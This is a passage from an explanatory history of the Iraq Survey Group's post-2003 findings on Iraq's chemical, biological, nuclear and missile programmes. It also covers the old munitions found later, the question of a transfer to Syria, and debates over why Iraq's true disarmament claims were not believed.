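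50,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 8%

75,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 12%

The ISG rounded this to 10 per cent or less. How much such a search can show depends on how widely Iraq had spread its weapons. If investigators check a random tenth of all storage places and never overlook a chemical shell, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding an arsenal hidden in one place, and about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least part of an arsenal spread over 20 places. The search was therefore better evidence against an arsenal handed out to army units than against a single hidden store. Before the war, analysts had thought Iraq was probably moving chemical munitions from depots to supply points around the country, so the search did test that belief. The ISG still conceded that a few large caches might remain.

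The ISG began with 104 ammunition supply points around Baghdad and narrowed these to 26 by looking for nearby artillery that could fire chemical rounds and for a type of water truck that analysts took for a decontamination vehicle. Most of the 26 were empty or destroyed, or held material that did not look chemical. Teams visited eight and found no chemical shells. They also investigated the Musayyib depot, which analysts had considered the most likely chemical storage site in the country, and found no chemical activity there. The ISG recovered two of the trucks near another depot and found no sign that anyone had used them for decontamination. Powell had pointed to a supposed decontamination truck in his speech to the Security Council.

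The physical search was too limited to support the ISG's conclusion by itself. The group relied more on Iraqi accounts of the 1991 destruction, above all Bilal's, and on what UN inspectors had already dug up. It also had an unusually valuable captured document, a letter from Husam Amin to Saddam's son Qusay. Amin headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, and he wrote the letter in August 1995, shortly after Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan. He listed the secrets that Kamal might reveal to the UN. These included the loading of biological agent into weapons, production at a vaccine plant and an undeclared missile project, but no existing weapons. Amin also told Qusay that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had told the UN.

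Amin acknowledged writing the letter, and the ISG judged it authentic. Inspectors were never meant to read it, so he had no reason to reassure them in it, and leaving a hidden arsenal off the list would have defeated the letter's purpose. He might not have known of such an arsenal, since many very senior Iraqis did not know before the war whether their country had banned weapons, but he did know about the biological programme, one of Iraq's most closely guarded secrets.

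### How sure the ISG was

The ISG expressed the most confidence about chemical weapons. In its key findings, it judged without qualification that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. The ISG was more cautious in the body of the chemical chapter, where it judged that Iraq had destroyed "almost all" of the prohibited weapons and said it was still concerned about hundreds of artillery shells.

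The ISG concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had steadily decayed afterwards. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme. It did find two cases in which scientists had kept documents and technology for enriching uranium, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume.

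The ISG found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles. Interviews and some documents suggested that none remained after 1991, but the ISG was more tentative about this than about chemical weapons.

The ISG was even less certain about biological weapons. It wrote that Iraq "appears to have destroyed" its undeclared weapons and "probably destroyed" its remaining bulk agent, but it lacked evidence that the destruction was complete. It could not calculate a material balance for the agent because it did not know with confidence how much each plant had made, how much had gone into weapons, how many weapons held each agent, or how much Iraq had destroyed. Of 47 mobile tanks suitable for storing agent, 22 were still missing, and the ISG had learned that Iraq later made more.

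In *Biological Warfare*, the ISG attached "important reservations" to its judgment that Iraq had secretly destroyed almost all its biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991. It gave four reasons:

- The danger on the ground had limited its ability to excavate sites and count fragments.
- Many of the officials it interviewed had lied to UNSCOM and might be lying again, although it thought most were being truthful.
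- Unread documents might contradict them.
- Someone might still find a stockpile, although it considered this very unlikely.

The ISG was more definite about the mobile factories that had featured heavily in the case for war. It questioned more than 60 people and found no evidence of the factories, whether equipment, documents or sites, but it did not rule out that they had existed. Two trailers that troops captured in 2003 were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

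The March 2005 addenda to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* covered several of the questions the report had left open, including how many old chemical weapons might remain and whether Iraq had moved weapons to Syria before the war.

### Iraq's claims compared with the evidence

The table compares Iraq's main claims with what the UN inspectors and the ISG found. The labels in the last column summarise the evidence, but the ISG did not use them.

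| What Iraq said | What the UN had verified | What the ISG concluded | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It destroyed 45 special warheads in 1991, 20 chemical and 25 biological | Remains of 43 to 45 | Iraq destroyed the declared warheads, but it may have made others, and the biological fills are uncertain | True on the number destroyed; undecided on contents and total made |
| It destroyed 157 biological R-400 bombs | Remains of 128 | Iraq destroyed at least 132, and the original number is uncertain | Largely true; exact number undecided |
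| It destroyed 527 chemical R-400 bombs | Remains consistent with that number | No evidence against the destruction, but Iraq had hidden its use of some chemical R-400s in March 1991 | Largely true |
| It dumped 1.5 tons of VX and destroyed the ingredients | Signs of dumping, and about 157 tons of one ingredient | Iraq disposed of them, but some amounts rest on Bilal's word | Probably true; amounts undecided |
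| It never put VX into weapons | Traces of broken-down VX on warhead fragments | Iraq dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988 | False |
| It lost 550 mustard shells after the Gulf War | No satisfactory explanation | Officials contradicted one another | Undecided |
| It kept all its bulk biological agent at al-Hakam and destroyed it there in July and August 1991 | Some anthrax dumped there, but not the amount | Iraq probably destroyed the agent, but lied about places and dates and probably about how much it had made | Destruction probably true; account false |
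| It destroyed its bacterial seed stocks | No proof of destruction | The ISG could not confirm this, and another official had kept some until 2003 | False for some stocks; undecided for the rest |
| It had no Scud-type missiles left | The fate of 817 of 819 imported missiles | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991 | Probably true |

Iraq had declared the VX bombs as part of a test of how well the agent kept in storage, when it had in fact used them in an attack in 1988. This confirmed that UNSCOM had been right to distrust Iraq's denials, but it did not mean that Iraq still had VX in 2003.

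Iraq had sent about 1,024 chemical R-400 bombs to its airbases, and several sources told the ISG that it had dropped a small share of them on Shia rebels in March 1991. According to the ISG, the UN regarded all these bombs as accounted for and did not know about the attacks. Iraq's false accounting concealed the attacks, but it did not conceal any remaining bombs.

Iraq's account of the biological R-400s balanced perfectly in two incompatible versions. Iraq said it had made 200 casings for biological use. In the 1990s it claimed to have filled and destroyed 157 at al-Aziziyah, destroyed 37 empty ones at the al-Muthanna complex under UNSCOM's supervision and thrown six defective ones into a river:

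157 + 37 + 6 = 200

Bilal later offered the ISG a different division. He said Iraqi officials had watched a videotape of the supervised destruction at al-Muthanna and counted 60 or 61 empty R-400s. Thirty had black stripes, which marked bombs with an inner coating for biological agent, and he believed the others had also been meant for it. With his figure of 133 or 134 for al-Aziziyah, the total again came to about 200:

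134 + 60 + 6 = 200

If Bilal was right, about two dozen of the bombs that inspectors were looking for at al-Aziziyah had never been there, because UNSCOM had already watched Iraq destroy them while they were empty. UNSCOM's records show 58 bombs destroyed at al-Muthanna, close enough to his figure of 60 to make his account plausible, but he was working backwards from an unverified total. The ISG did not rule out that fragments of up to 25 bombs remained undiscovered, and thought any bomb that had survived intact would probably contain only degraded agent.

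### The anthrax near the palace

For years, UN inspectors believed that Iraq had made more anthrax than the 8,500 litres it declared. The Washington Times (2005) put the suspected extra production at 1,800 gallons, or about 6,800 litres. Iraq said it had destroyed its leftover stock at al-Hakam, but inspectors could not confirm the amount. They repeatedly asked whether Iraq had stored agent anywhere else, and Iraqi officials said it had not.

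They were lying. In April 1991, Rihab Taha's staff had moved some of the anthrax and botulinum agent to a bungalow near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, where they kept it until May. They were supposed to return it to al-Hakam for disposal, but instead they deactivated it and dumped it near the bungalow, on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard. The Washington Times reported that Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took part in the ISG's questioning, dated the dumping to July 1991.

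When Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in 1995, the people involved agreed not to disclose that they had poured anthrax on the ground beside Saddam's guards, because telling the UN would also have meant telling his security services. They still had reason to be afraid years later. Before inspectors returned in 2002, Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan warned more than 400 scientists of dire consequences if the inspectors found anything that hindered the lifting of sanctions. Rihab Taha and her colleagues did not reveal what they had done until several months after the invasion.

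The ISG could not establish how many senior officials knew. Ahmad Murtada, who headed the centre that ran the biological programme, denied knowing, but the evidence suggested that he did. The ISG was unsure whether Amir al-Sa'adi and Husam Amin, who presented Iraq's case to the inspectors, knew. Some of the officials who gave the UN a false account of the anthrax may therefore have believed it themselves because their scientists were too afraid to tell them the truth.

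The Washington Times reported that the confession appeared to have solved the mystery of the missing anthrax, but the ISG did not draw that conclusion. The scientists had told the ISG that correcting the story would not have changed the material balance. If that was true, the Radwaniyah anthrax was already part of Iraq's declared total, so it could not be the extra anthrax that inspectors suspected. The confession would then explain a lie about where Iraq had destroyed its anthrax, but not the disagreement about how much it had made.

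The ISG had other evidence that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared. A former programme worker said that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of growth medium, which it had reported as lost, to produce undeclared anthrax. Some of this work supposedly took place at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, where Iraq had admitted making only botulinum toxin. UNSCOM had found anthrax in equipment there. An assistant manager remembered smelling growth medium from the closed-off part of the plant two or three times a week between July 1990 and July 1991, although Iraq had declared production there only in November and December 1990. The ISG tried several times to confirm the story with people who should have known, but failed. It still judged that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax.

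The ISG also heard of other places where Iraq had disposed of anthrax. A scientist described the destruction of three tons at al-Aziziyah, which the ISG believed was only part of the undeclared stock. Bilal said that the Iraqi excavation there in early 2003 had uncovered two destroyed tanks and pieces of a third, but other participants did not confirm the third. In 1997 one of Taha's assistants had let slip to UN inspectors that he had emptied tanks of anthrax in the desert near al-Nibai.

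The ISG thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003, although it could not document that all of it was gone. UNMOVIC was therefore probably right that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, but wrong to presume that about 10,000 litres had survived.

### The 550 mustard shells

The missing mustard shells are harder to dismiss. Inspectors discovered the problem in 1996, when they noticed discrepancies in Iraq's accounts of its weapons. Iraq said that shortly after the Gulf War it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. That was a small number compared with the 54,000 chemical artillery shells Iraq said it had used between 1983 and 1988. But mustard agent keeps well, and the ISG warned that the missing shells would still be highly toxic.

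Most of the officials the Iraq Survey Group questioned repeated what Iraq had told the UN, that the shells had burned by accident on a trailer near Karbala, south-west of Baghdad. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who had run Iraq's military industries, said in August 2003 that Iraq had kept all 550 shells for future use, and that early that year the Special Republican Guard was holding them at Suwayrah, south-east of the capital. According to Huwaysh, the committee that oversaw Iraq's dealings with inspectors discussed the shells and decided to declare them, and Iraq did so just before the invasion.

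Amir Rashid, the former oil minister, agreed that the committee had discussed mustard shells in February or March 2003. But he said it had discussed whether burned shells at a proving ground near Fallujah were connected with those reported to have burned on the trailer. Husam Amin did not remember any discussion of shells at Suwayrah. He said Sa'adi had told him in early 2003 that the shells had been on the trailer.

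One weakness in Huwaysh's version is that neither Amin nor Rashid described Iraq declaring 550 surviving shells on the eve of the war. Such a declaration would have been the most important disclosure of the whole inspection, and Amin's office would have handled it. But Huwaysh had little to gain by inventing a hidden stock, and the detail he gave about its location could be checked. The other officials had told the UN the Karbala story for years and had a reason to stay with it.

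The ISG did not determine whether Iraq had destroyed all 550 shells. It wrote that reports of intact shells in an unknown location had undermined Iraq's earlier assurances that it had destroyed them all. If all 550 had survived, keeping them would have violated Resolution 687, but they would have been far less than the stockpile of 100 to 500 tons that American agencies had described in 2002.

### What counts against an innocent reading

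Between 1991 and 2003, Iraq's intelligence service ran secret laboratories that it never declared and the UN never inspected. Scientists there studied poisons for assassinations. They tested some on people, who died, and the ISG believed these experiments continued until the mid-1990s. Some sources said the service's chemists also planned to make mustard and the nerve agent sarin.

The ISG found no evidence that the laboratories had produced chemical or biological agents for military use, but its evidence was poor. In April 2003, investigators found chemicals, equipment and partly destroyed documents at a Baghdad warehouse. When a team returned in July, everything was gone. A former intelligence officer said that colleagues had gone back in late April to destroy what remained, and that the service had moved material there at the beginning of 2003 to keep it from UN inspectors. Iraq was therefore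 still hiding things during the final inspections, although not the arsenal that the inspectors were looking for.

Iraq had not destroyed all its seed stocks either, the small samples of live bacteria from which a laboratory can grow more. Taha said that in mid-1991 she gave the intelligence service a box of no more than 25 vials for safekeeping, got it back from Amin in early 1992 and destroyed the contents on Kamal's orders. The ISG could not verify this. It did recover three vials from a scientist who had kept them until 2003. Two held the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, and one held a bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. Three vials were not a weapon, but because more bacteria can be grown from them, the quantity matters much less than it does with mustard or VX. The ISG thought that properly stored samples could still be alive.

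In late 2002, weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, officials reportedly ordered Amin's staff to collect every document that showed a discrepancy between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The papers filled 16 boxes, which the intelligence service was to hide or dispose of. If the report is true, then despite complaining that it had no proof left to give, Iraq still had records that could have helped inspectors understand the discrepancies, and chose to conceal them because they would have drawn attention to those discrepancies.

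### What Saddam intended

The ISG concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild Iraq's banned weapons once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered. His main motive was fear of Iran. He hoped eventually to have nuclear weapons, but meant to concentrate on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. His first aim was to escape the sanctions, and he would not risk that by restarting a weapons programme too early.

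The ISG found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges between 400 and 1,000 kilometres and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, all well beyond the 150-kilometre limit. None had reached production. Iraq had also rebuilt parts of its chemical industry, and the ISG judged that it could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. One expert thought nerve agents would have taken up to two years and required imported ingredients, which Iraq had apparently not tried to buy in bulk.

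The evidence of what Saddam planned to do with this capacity was less direct. He had no written plan for reviving the weapons and no staff working on one. His subordinates said they understood his wishes from long experience and occasional firm remarks. According to Huwaysh, Saddam asked him in 1999 how quickly Iraq could start making chemical agents again. Huwaysh consulted four officials and told Saddam that mustard would take six months. Saddam never raised the matter with him again. The question shows interest, but Saddam would presumably have followed up if he had decided to restart production.

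Duelfer argued that investigators should not expect to find written orders, because Saddam often led by hints and his ministers survived by guessing what he wanted. This is a fair description of the government, but it makes the finding about Saddam's intentions hard to test. By this reasoning, a written order would have supported the finding but the lack of one does not count against it, so the case depends on the impressions of frightened subordinates, many of them prisoners. Duelfer himself recorded evidence that Iraq's weapons ambitions were negotiable. In the 1990s, senior Iraqis used him and other intermediaries to propose talks with Washington, and some suggested that Iraq might give up those ambitions in return for a security relationship with the United States.

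The ISG found that Iraq remained interested in nuclear and chemical weapons from the mid-1990s, but it found no discussion of biological weapons at the presidential level in that period. It had no direct evidence that Iraq planned a new biological programme after the demolition of al-Hakam in 1996.

### Intent and possession

At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2004, the Republican chairman, John Warner, emphasised Saddam's intention to pursue weapons and his ability to make chemical agents quickly. Senator Levin, the senior Democrat, replied that the United States had not gone to war over future intentions. The Bush administration had told Americans that Iraq possessed stockpiles, and the ISG had found none. Warner's points were largely accurate but did not refute Levin's argument.

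Investigators could test whether Iraq had weapons in 2003 by searching sites, counting fragments and tracing what happened to particular weapons. No search could settle what Saddam would have done if sanctions had ended. A government can have no weapons but intend to build some, or have a few forgotten shells and no plan to use them. The remedies also differ, since governments would have had to find and destroy a hidden stockpile but could have met a threat to rebuild with the long-term monitoring that Resolution 687 already required.

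In the ISG's account, Saddam gave up his weapons because he wanted to be free of sanctions, and the discovery of a hidden arsenal would have prolonged them or brought an attack. Duelfer called the destruction "a tactical retreat". If he was right, Saddam destroyed the weapons partly because he hoped to have such weapons again later. Before the war, that ambition had made it seem obvious that he had kept them.

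## Since 2004: old munitions found later and challenges to the finding

In April 2005 the US government published six addenda to the Duelfer report. In a covering note for the Iraq Survey Group, Duelfer wrote that he had confidence in the report's overall picture. He thought any surprise was most likely to involve biological weapons, because a biological programme needs only small facilities that leave few traces. Most reports of hidden weapons had turned out to be scams or mistakes, and a "very limited number" had led to chemical munitions made before 1990.

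The addenda contained little new fieldwork. The ISG had stopped visiting sites in November 2004 because of the danger, and afterwards it interviewed only detainees at one camp and former staff of the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one addendum predicted that small numbers of degraded chemical weapons would keep turning up but would not be "a militarily significant threat". American troops eventually recovered about 5,000, far more than "small numbers" suggests.

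### What American forces found

Between May and July 2004 the Iraq Survey Group obtained 53 chemical munitions, all apparently from stocks that predated the 1991 Gulf War. Forty-one were rockets from Khamisiyah, a depot where American troops had blown up bunkers in 1991 without knowing that they held chemical weapons. UNSCOM had never accounted for 350 to 400 of the rockets stored there. Most of those recovered in 2004 were broken, burned or badly deteriorated. Another 11 were artillery shells designed for mustard agent, and the ISG found only residue or traces of mustard in some of them.

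The last of the 53, a sarin shell, was more worrying. On 16 May 2004 an American unit found it near Baghdad airport in a roadside bomb made by insurgents, who may have thought it was an ordinary explosive shell. It was a "binary" shell, which keeps the two ingredients of sarin apart until it is fired, so they last much longer than ready-mixed sarin. Iraq had told the UN that it had tested such shells. The ISG could not establish how many Iraq had made, but judged that only a handful of filled ones would have existed after the Gulf War.

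By September 2006 the total had reached at least 501, according to *Iraq: Chemical Weapons Continue to be Recovered*, a partly declassified report by the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (2006). Of these, 448 were warheads for the Borak, a short-range rocket. The other 53 equal the ISG's total from 2004, so the munitions found since then were apparently all Borak warheads, with no more binary shells among them.

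Many of the Boraks probably came from one man. Rediff (2015), relaying a New York Times report, described how the CIA repeatedly bought nerve-agent rockets from a secretive Iraqi seller in 2005 and 2006 to keep them away from militants. The agency acquired and destroyed at least 400 Boraks this way. The dates and rocket type suggest that the army included these purchases in its count of 501.

The public learned the full scale of the finds in October 2014, when the New York Times published an investigation by C. J. Chivers. NTI's *Iraq Chemical Overview*, a fact sheet by an American non-profit, gives his total as about 5,000 warheads, shells and aerial bombs, all made before 1991. Just Security's *Chemical Weapons and Secrecy* dates the finds to between 2004 and 2011 and adds that the Pentagon reported more than 4,500 to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2009.

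| Number | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | May to July 2004 | 41 rockets, 11 mustard shells and one binary sarin shell, many empty or nearly so |
| At least 400 | 2005 and 2006 | Borak rockets that the CIA bought, many containing sarin |
| At least 501 | May 2004 to September 2006 | Filled and unfilled munitions, including 448 Borak warheads |
| More than 4,500 | Up to 2009 | The total that the Pentagon reported to the OPCW |
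| About 5,000 | 2004 to 2011 | The New York Times total |

These counts overlap, so adding them together would count some munitions more than once. The larger totals also combine filled and empty munitions, so they don't show how many still held agent.

The OPCW checked American and British records of the finds during a visit in September 2009. It released its two reports on the visit only in November 2014, after the press coverage, as its *Reports of the Technical Secretariat for the Purpose of Reviewing Documentation* (2014) explains.

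Secrecy made the munitions more dangerous for the people who handled them. Chivers documented that at least 17 American soldiers and seven Iraqi police officers had been exposed to chemical agents. The Lowy Institute's *ISIS and Iraq's chemical weapons* (2014), a commentary on the investigation, notes that disbelief or denial by the authorities left injured soldiers without proper treatment. A Pentagon review then found that 734 service members had reported possible exposure. That figure counts reports from health questionnaires and medical records, not injuries, and according to the magazine Chemistry World it covered service in Afghanistan as well as Iraq.

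### The claim that the finds proved the pre-war case

On 21 June 2006 Senator Rick Santorum and Representative Peter Hoekstra, both Republicans, circulated a declassified summary of an earlier army report. "We now have found stockpiles," Santorum said, according to CBS News' *Weapons Found In Iraq Old, Unusable*. The summary, which National Review reproduced, stated that coalition forces had recovered about 500 munitions "which contain degraded mustard or sarin nerve agent". The army's fuller report that September listed 501 munitions but described them as "filled and unfilled", so the summary had the number about right but probably overstated how many held agent.

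Intelligence officials told CBS that the weapons were too degraded to use as designed, that Saddam's government had not maintained them, and that there was no evidence that any had been made after 1991. They also said that troops had found them one or two at a time, or perhaps in slightly larger groups. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's rocket purchases, which were still secret at the time, unless the seller delivered only a few rockets at a time.

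Some who dismissed the claim overstated their case. David Kay, the ISG's first chief weapons investigator, said that sarin from the 1980s had become less toxic than most of what Americans keep under the kitchen sink. A week later Colonel John Chu, who commanded the army's intelligence centre, told a House committee that the munitions were too corroded to fire but that any sarin left in them was still toxic. Quigley (2006) reported his testimony for the military's press service in *Munitions Found in Iraq Meet WMD Criteria, Official Says*.

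Laboratory results supported Chu. According to a New York Times account quoted by Power Line, a conservative American blog, Borak rockets recovered in 2004 contained at most 4 per cent sarin, but samples from 2005 reached 13 per cent, and a 2006 record listed up to 25 per cent. One internal report warned that the rockets would be more hazardous than the military had thought.

Representative Curt Weldon made the legal argument that the UN's disarmament resolution, Resolution 687, "didn't say pre-'91 chemical weapons" (The Washington Times, 2006). He was right, because the resolution covered every chemical weapon in Iraq, whatever its age. Iraq's statement in 2002 that it had none was therefore false. In *Why Iraq’s Chemical Weapons Are a Lingering Threat*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2014) likewise stressed that Saddam had failed to destroy weapons as the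 UN required.

But a breach of the resolution is not the same as the stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agent that American agencies described before the war. When the army's intelligence centre modelled the danger from a Borak, it assumed a payload of 4.88 kilograms. If all 448 warheads had been full, they would have held:

448 × 4.88 kg ≈ 2,190 kg

That is about 2 per cent of the lowest pre-war estimate. At 25 per cent purity, the highest recorded, it would have contained about 550 kilograms of pure sarin. Insurgents could have killed many people with that amount, but it did not show that the agencies had been right. The Washington Times reported that even the Bush administration, which had the most to gain from Santorum's argument, disagreed with congressional Republicans about how significant the finds were.

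### A hidden arsenal, new production or lost stock

The old munitions found later could mean that Iraq had kept a usable arsenal, made new weapons after 1991, or lost track of part of a very large old stock.

The case for new production is the weakest. The ISG, the army and the New York Times all dated the munitions to before the Gulf War, and UNMOVIC (2004) had no evidence that Iraq filled any chemical munitions after the Security Council passed Resolution 687. Hoekstra hinted that Iraq might have filled old shells later, on the grounds that the army considered the agent potentially lethal. But Chu told Congress that scientists did not know exactly how sarin breaks down. Purer sarin than expected may only mean that some of Iraq's sarin was better made, or broke down more slowly, than scientists had assumed.

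A government that kept an arsenal for use would have needed to maintain it and tell some commanders where it was. Most of the recovered munitions with known details were corroded, damaged or unmarked. Iraq also used no chemical weapons against the 2003 invasion, when its government was fighting for survival. The best evidence for a deliberate reserve is the Boraks, because a man who could sell 400 of them had presumably found, or knew of, at least one large store. An army unit could have hidden that store or abandoned it. An Iraqi source told the ISG that troops retreating in the Gulf War had left behind several hundred chemical munitions. The ISG searched the forward depots and found nothing, but looters had had 12 years to remove what was there.

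Poor bookkeeping explains most of the finds without difficulty. Even 5,000 munitions are a small share of the 127,941, filled and empty, that Iraq had declared for January 1991:

5,000 ÷ 127,941 ≈ 4%

The share of lost stock may be smaller, since some of the finds could have come from the roughly 101,000 chemical munitions that Iraq had already used in combat in the 1980s. Another source told the ISG that chemical shells often got mixed with ordinary ones when Iraq moved them towards the front, and that nobody accounted for them again. The 1991 destruction also left some munitions intact, including eight R-400 bombs at al-Aziziyah, and looters could have taken intact munitions from the demolition pits. No one could have told from the ingots of melted-down rockets whether a few hundred rockets were missing. Lieutenant General Michael Maples, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told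 Congress in 2006 that Saddam's government "did a very poor job of accountability of munitions".

The finds qualify the ISG's conclusion more than they contradict it. Iraq did destroy most of its hidden chemical weapons, but thousands of old munitions, some dangerous, were still scattered around the country, and Iraq's leaders may not have known about many of them. Some of the mustard shells may have been among the missing 550, but the ISG could not tell whether Iraq had ever declared the shells the ISG had recovered.

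### The bunkers at Al Muthanna

Iraq's new government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and became bound by it on 12 February 2009. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010), Iraq declared five former production facilities and the contents of two bunkers at Al Muthanna, once the centre of its chemical weapons programme.

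UNSCOM had sealed those bunkers in the 1990s, so inspectors already knew about them. NTI's fact sheet cites a 2004 UN report that listed 2,500 sarin-filled rockets at the site, along with 180 tons of sodium cyanide, a poisonous industrial chemical, and containers contaminated with mustard agent. The weapons dated from the 1980s and were unlikely to be of military use.

Iraq could not count the weapons because the bunkers were too dangerous to enter, so it based its declaration on UNSCOM's records. The OPCW left Iraq out of its worldwide total for declared chemical weapons, but it did not treat the missing inventory as evidence of cheating. It began talks with Iraq about how to destroy the bunkers' contents. By then Iraq had a government that wanted the weapons destroyed, and the inspectors who sealed the bunkers had left a record that did not depend on Iraq's claims.

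Iraq submitted a destruction plan in November 2013 and meant to start work by the end of 2014. In June 2014 fighters from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had overrun much of northern Iraq, captured the site. Hart's *Chemical disarmament in conflict areas* quotes the Iraqi ambassador's account that staff watched looters on the surveillance cameras before the fighters disabled the system. Iraqi forces later recaptured the complex. Kurdish officials accused Islamic State of several chemical attacks over the following months, but these involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical, not old sarin rockets.

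Work on the bunkers began in 2017. On 13 March 2018 the OPCW's director-general congratulated Iraq on completing the destruction of its chemical weapons remnants. Diplomat Magazine's *Iraq completed Destruction of Chemical Weapons Remnants* (2018) reprinted the statement. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of four former production facilities and approved the conversion of another site to other uses, subject to ten more years of inspections. These five were all the facilities Iraq had declared. The announcement covered the declared remnants, so old shells could still have been buried elsewhere in Iraq.

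### Did Iraq send weapons to Syria?

If Iraq had moved its weapons abroad before the invasion, the ISG could have searched the whole country and found nothing. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate in October 2004 that he could not yet say definitively whether this had happened, although he judged that Iraq had kept no stocks.

An ISG working group spent several months investigating whether Iraq had moved banned weapons to Syria. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD Move Themselves, Maybe to Syria* (2005) reproduces the addendum containing its findings. Syria had helped Iraq evade sanctions, so the two governments had trading routes and some experience of secret deals. The group also had evidence that a Syrian security officer had started a discussion about possible cooperation on banned weapons. It had received reports that material, possibly including such weapons, had left Iraq, and it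 considered these reports "sufficiently credible to merit further investigation".

However, no detainee's testimony supported a transfer. Senior policy, weapons and intelligence officials all denied knowing of any leftover weapons that Iraq could have sent. They had reasons to lie, and Saddam's government kept many secrets from its own officials, so the ISG did not treat their denials as conclusive. It judged an official transfer unlikely but could not rule out that somebody had unofficially moved limited amounts of weapons-related material.

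The growing danger in Iraq stopped the investigation before the ISG had followed all its leads. The group drew up a plan to resume the work but was due to disband in April 2005. It also thought that more work could confirm or discredit individual reports but might never establish what had crossed the border unless investigators found original documents recording a transfer.

Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the addendum. The Washington Times reported that the CIA could not rule out a transfer, while the Washington Post reported that investigators had found no evidence that Syria had hidden Iraqi arms. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control specialist who founded Arms Control Wonk, thought the Post was more accurate. He pointed out that the Washington Times had quoted "sufficiently credible" without explaining that the phrase referred only to whether the reports deserved more investigation.

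The Iraq Inquiry repeated the ISG's judgement in 2016 without revising it. Inspectors had also dug up the remains of most of Iraq's biological bombs and nearly all its special warheads, which limits what Iraq could have sent to Syria. A convoy might have carried documents, equipment or a few surviving weapons, but a large arsenal would have had to come from stocks that nobody has shown to exist. Syria's chemical weapons don't point to an Iraqi source either, since by 2014 Syria had declared 12 production facilities of its own.

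## Since 2004: why Iraq could not make a true claim believable

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) found that Iraq's main claim was largely true, which left the question of why Iraq had made it so hard to believe. American interrogators asked Saddam Hussein about this after his capture in December 2003. According to *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture at Oxford by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), Saddam conceded that Iraq had been wrong to destroy some of its weapons without UN supervision. When the interrogators asked whether it had also been wrong not to disclose everything, he replied, "That's a very good question," and never answered it.

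Scholars now have better evidence than the answers Saddam gave as a prisoner. The invading forces captured millions of pages of government records. Saddam also routinely recorded his meetings with advisers, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) used those recordings to trace how Iraq's leaders saw the inspections. Braut-Hegghammer collected the personal papers of Iraqi officials and scientists, and of the inspectors they dealt with. What Saddam told his ministers in 1995 is usually better evidence of his motives than what he said in captivity in 2004, although he presumably knew he was being recorded in those meetings.

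### A bluff aimed at Iran

After the invasion, the best-known explanation was that Saddam had been bluffing. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, and he still feared an Iranian attack. According to this theory, he gave up his weapons to escape sanctions but left enough doubt to deter Iran, so he could never let inspectors confirm that the weapons were gone.

UN inspectors had suggested something similar to Washington and London as early as 1992, according to Braut-Hegghammer. They also reported privately then that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. People who held this view in 1992 also worked on the investigation after 2003, so its conclusions were not fully independent of the earlier guess.

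The theory became popular after an FBI agent, George Piro, interrogated Saddam. In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, the historian Samuel Helfont (2023) recounts that after weeks of questioning Saddam let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion. Piro concluded that Saddam had disarmed but wanted to keep Iran unsure. The National Security Archive (2013), an American group that publishes declassified documents, went further and summarised the interview as Saddam admitting he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing.

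The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study commissioned by the US government, seemed to confirm this. Several senior Iraqis told its researchers that for months after the invasion they had thought Iraq might still have hidden weapons, though none claimed direct knowledge of any. One general called Saddam's policy "deterrence by doubt".

There is good evidence that Saddam feared Iran, but much less that he chose to bluff. Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in the captured records, and no solid evidence that any Iraqi claimed before 2003 to have the weapons. The general later withdrew his phrase, explaining that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". Saddam denied having the weapons in private as well as in public. At a meeting in 1998, he told senior colleagues who might suspect a hidden arsenal, "We have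 nothing; not even one screw."

Many of them did not believe Saddam, according to Braut-Hegghammer. They had seen Iraq lie about its weapons for years, so they could have suspected a hidden arsenal without any hint from him. Their suspicions after the war are therefore weak evidence that he was bluffing.

Saddam could have bluffed without a written order, simply by leaving questions unanswered. But a bluff would have prolonged sanctions, and the recordings show him and his advisers looking for ways to end them. The Iraqi Perspectives study also found that he changed his approach. According to *About Those Iraqi WMD*, an account of the study from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, Saddam decided in late 2002 to cooperate so as "not to give President Bush any excuses to start a war". A deliberate bluff therefore cannot explain why Iraq failed to convince the inspectors that winter.

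One version of the theory, told from inside the American intelligence agencies and carried by CBS News, is an attempt to resolve this contradiction. In this version, Saddam hid his disarmament from Iran but expected the CIA to discover it and Washington then to lift the sanctions. But this still assumes that he meant to mislead Iran, and the records offer little support for that. Even if he was glad that Iran was unsure, he may not have kept the inspectors uncertain for that purpose.

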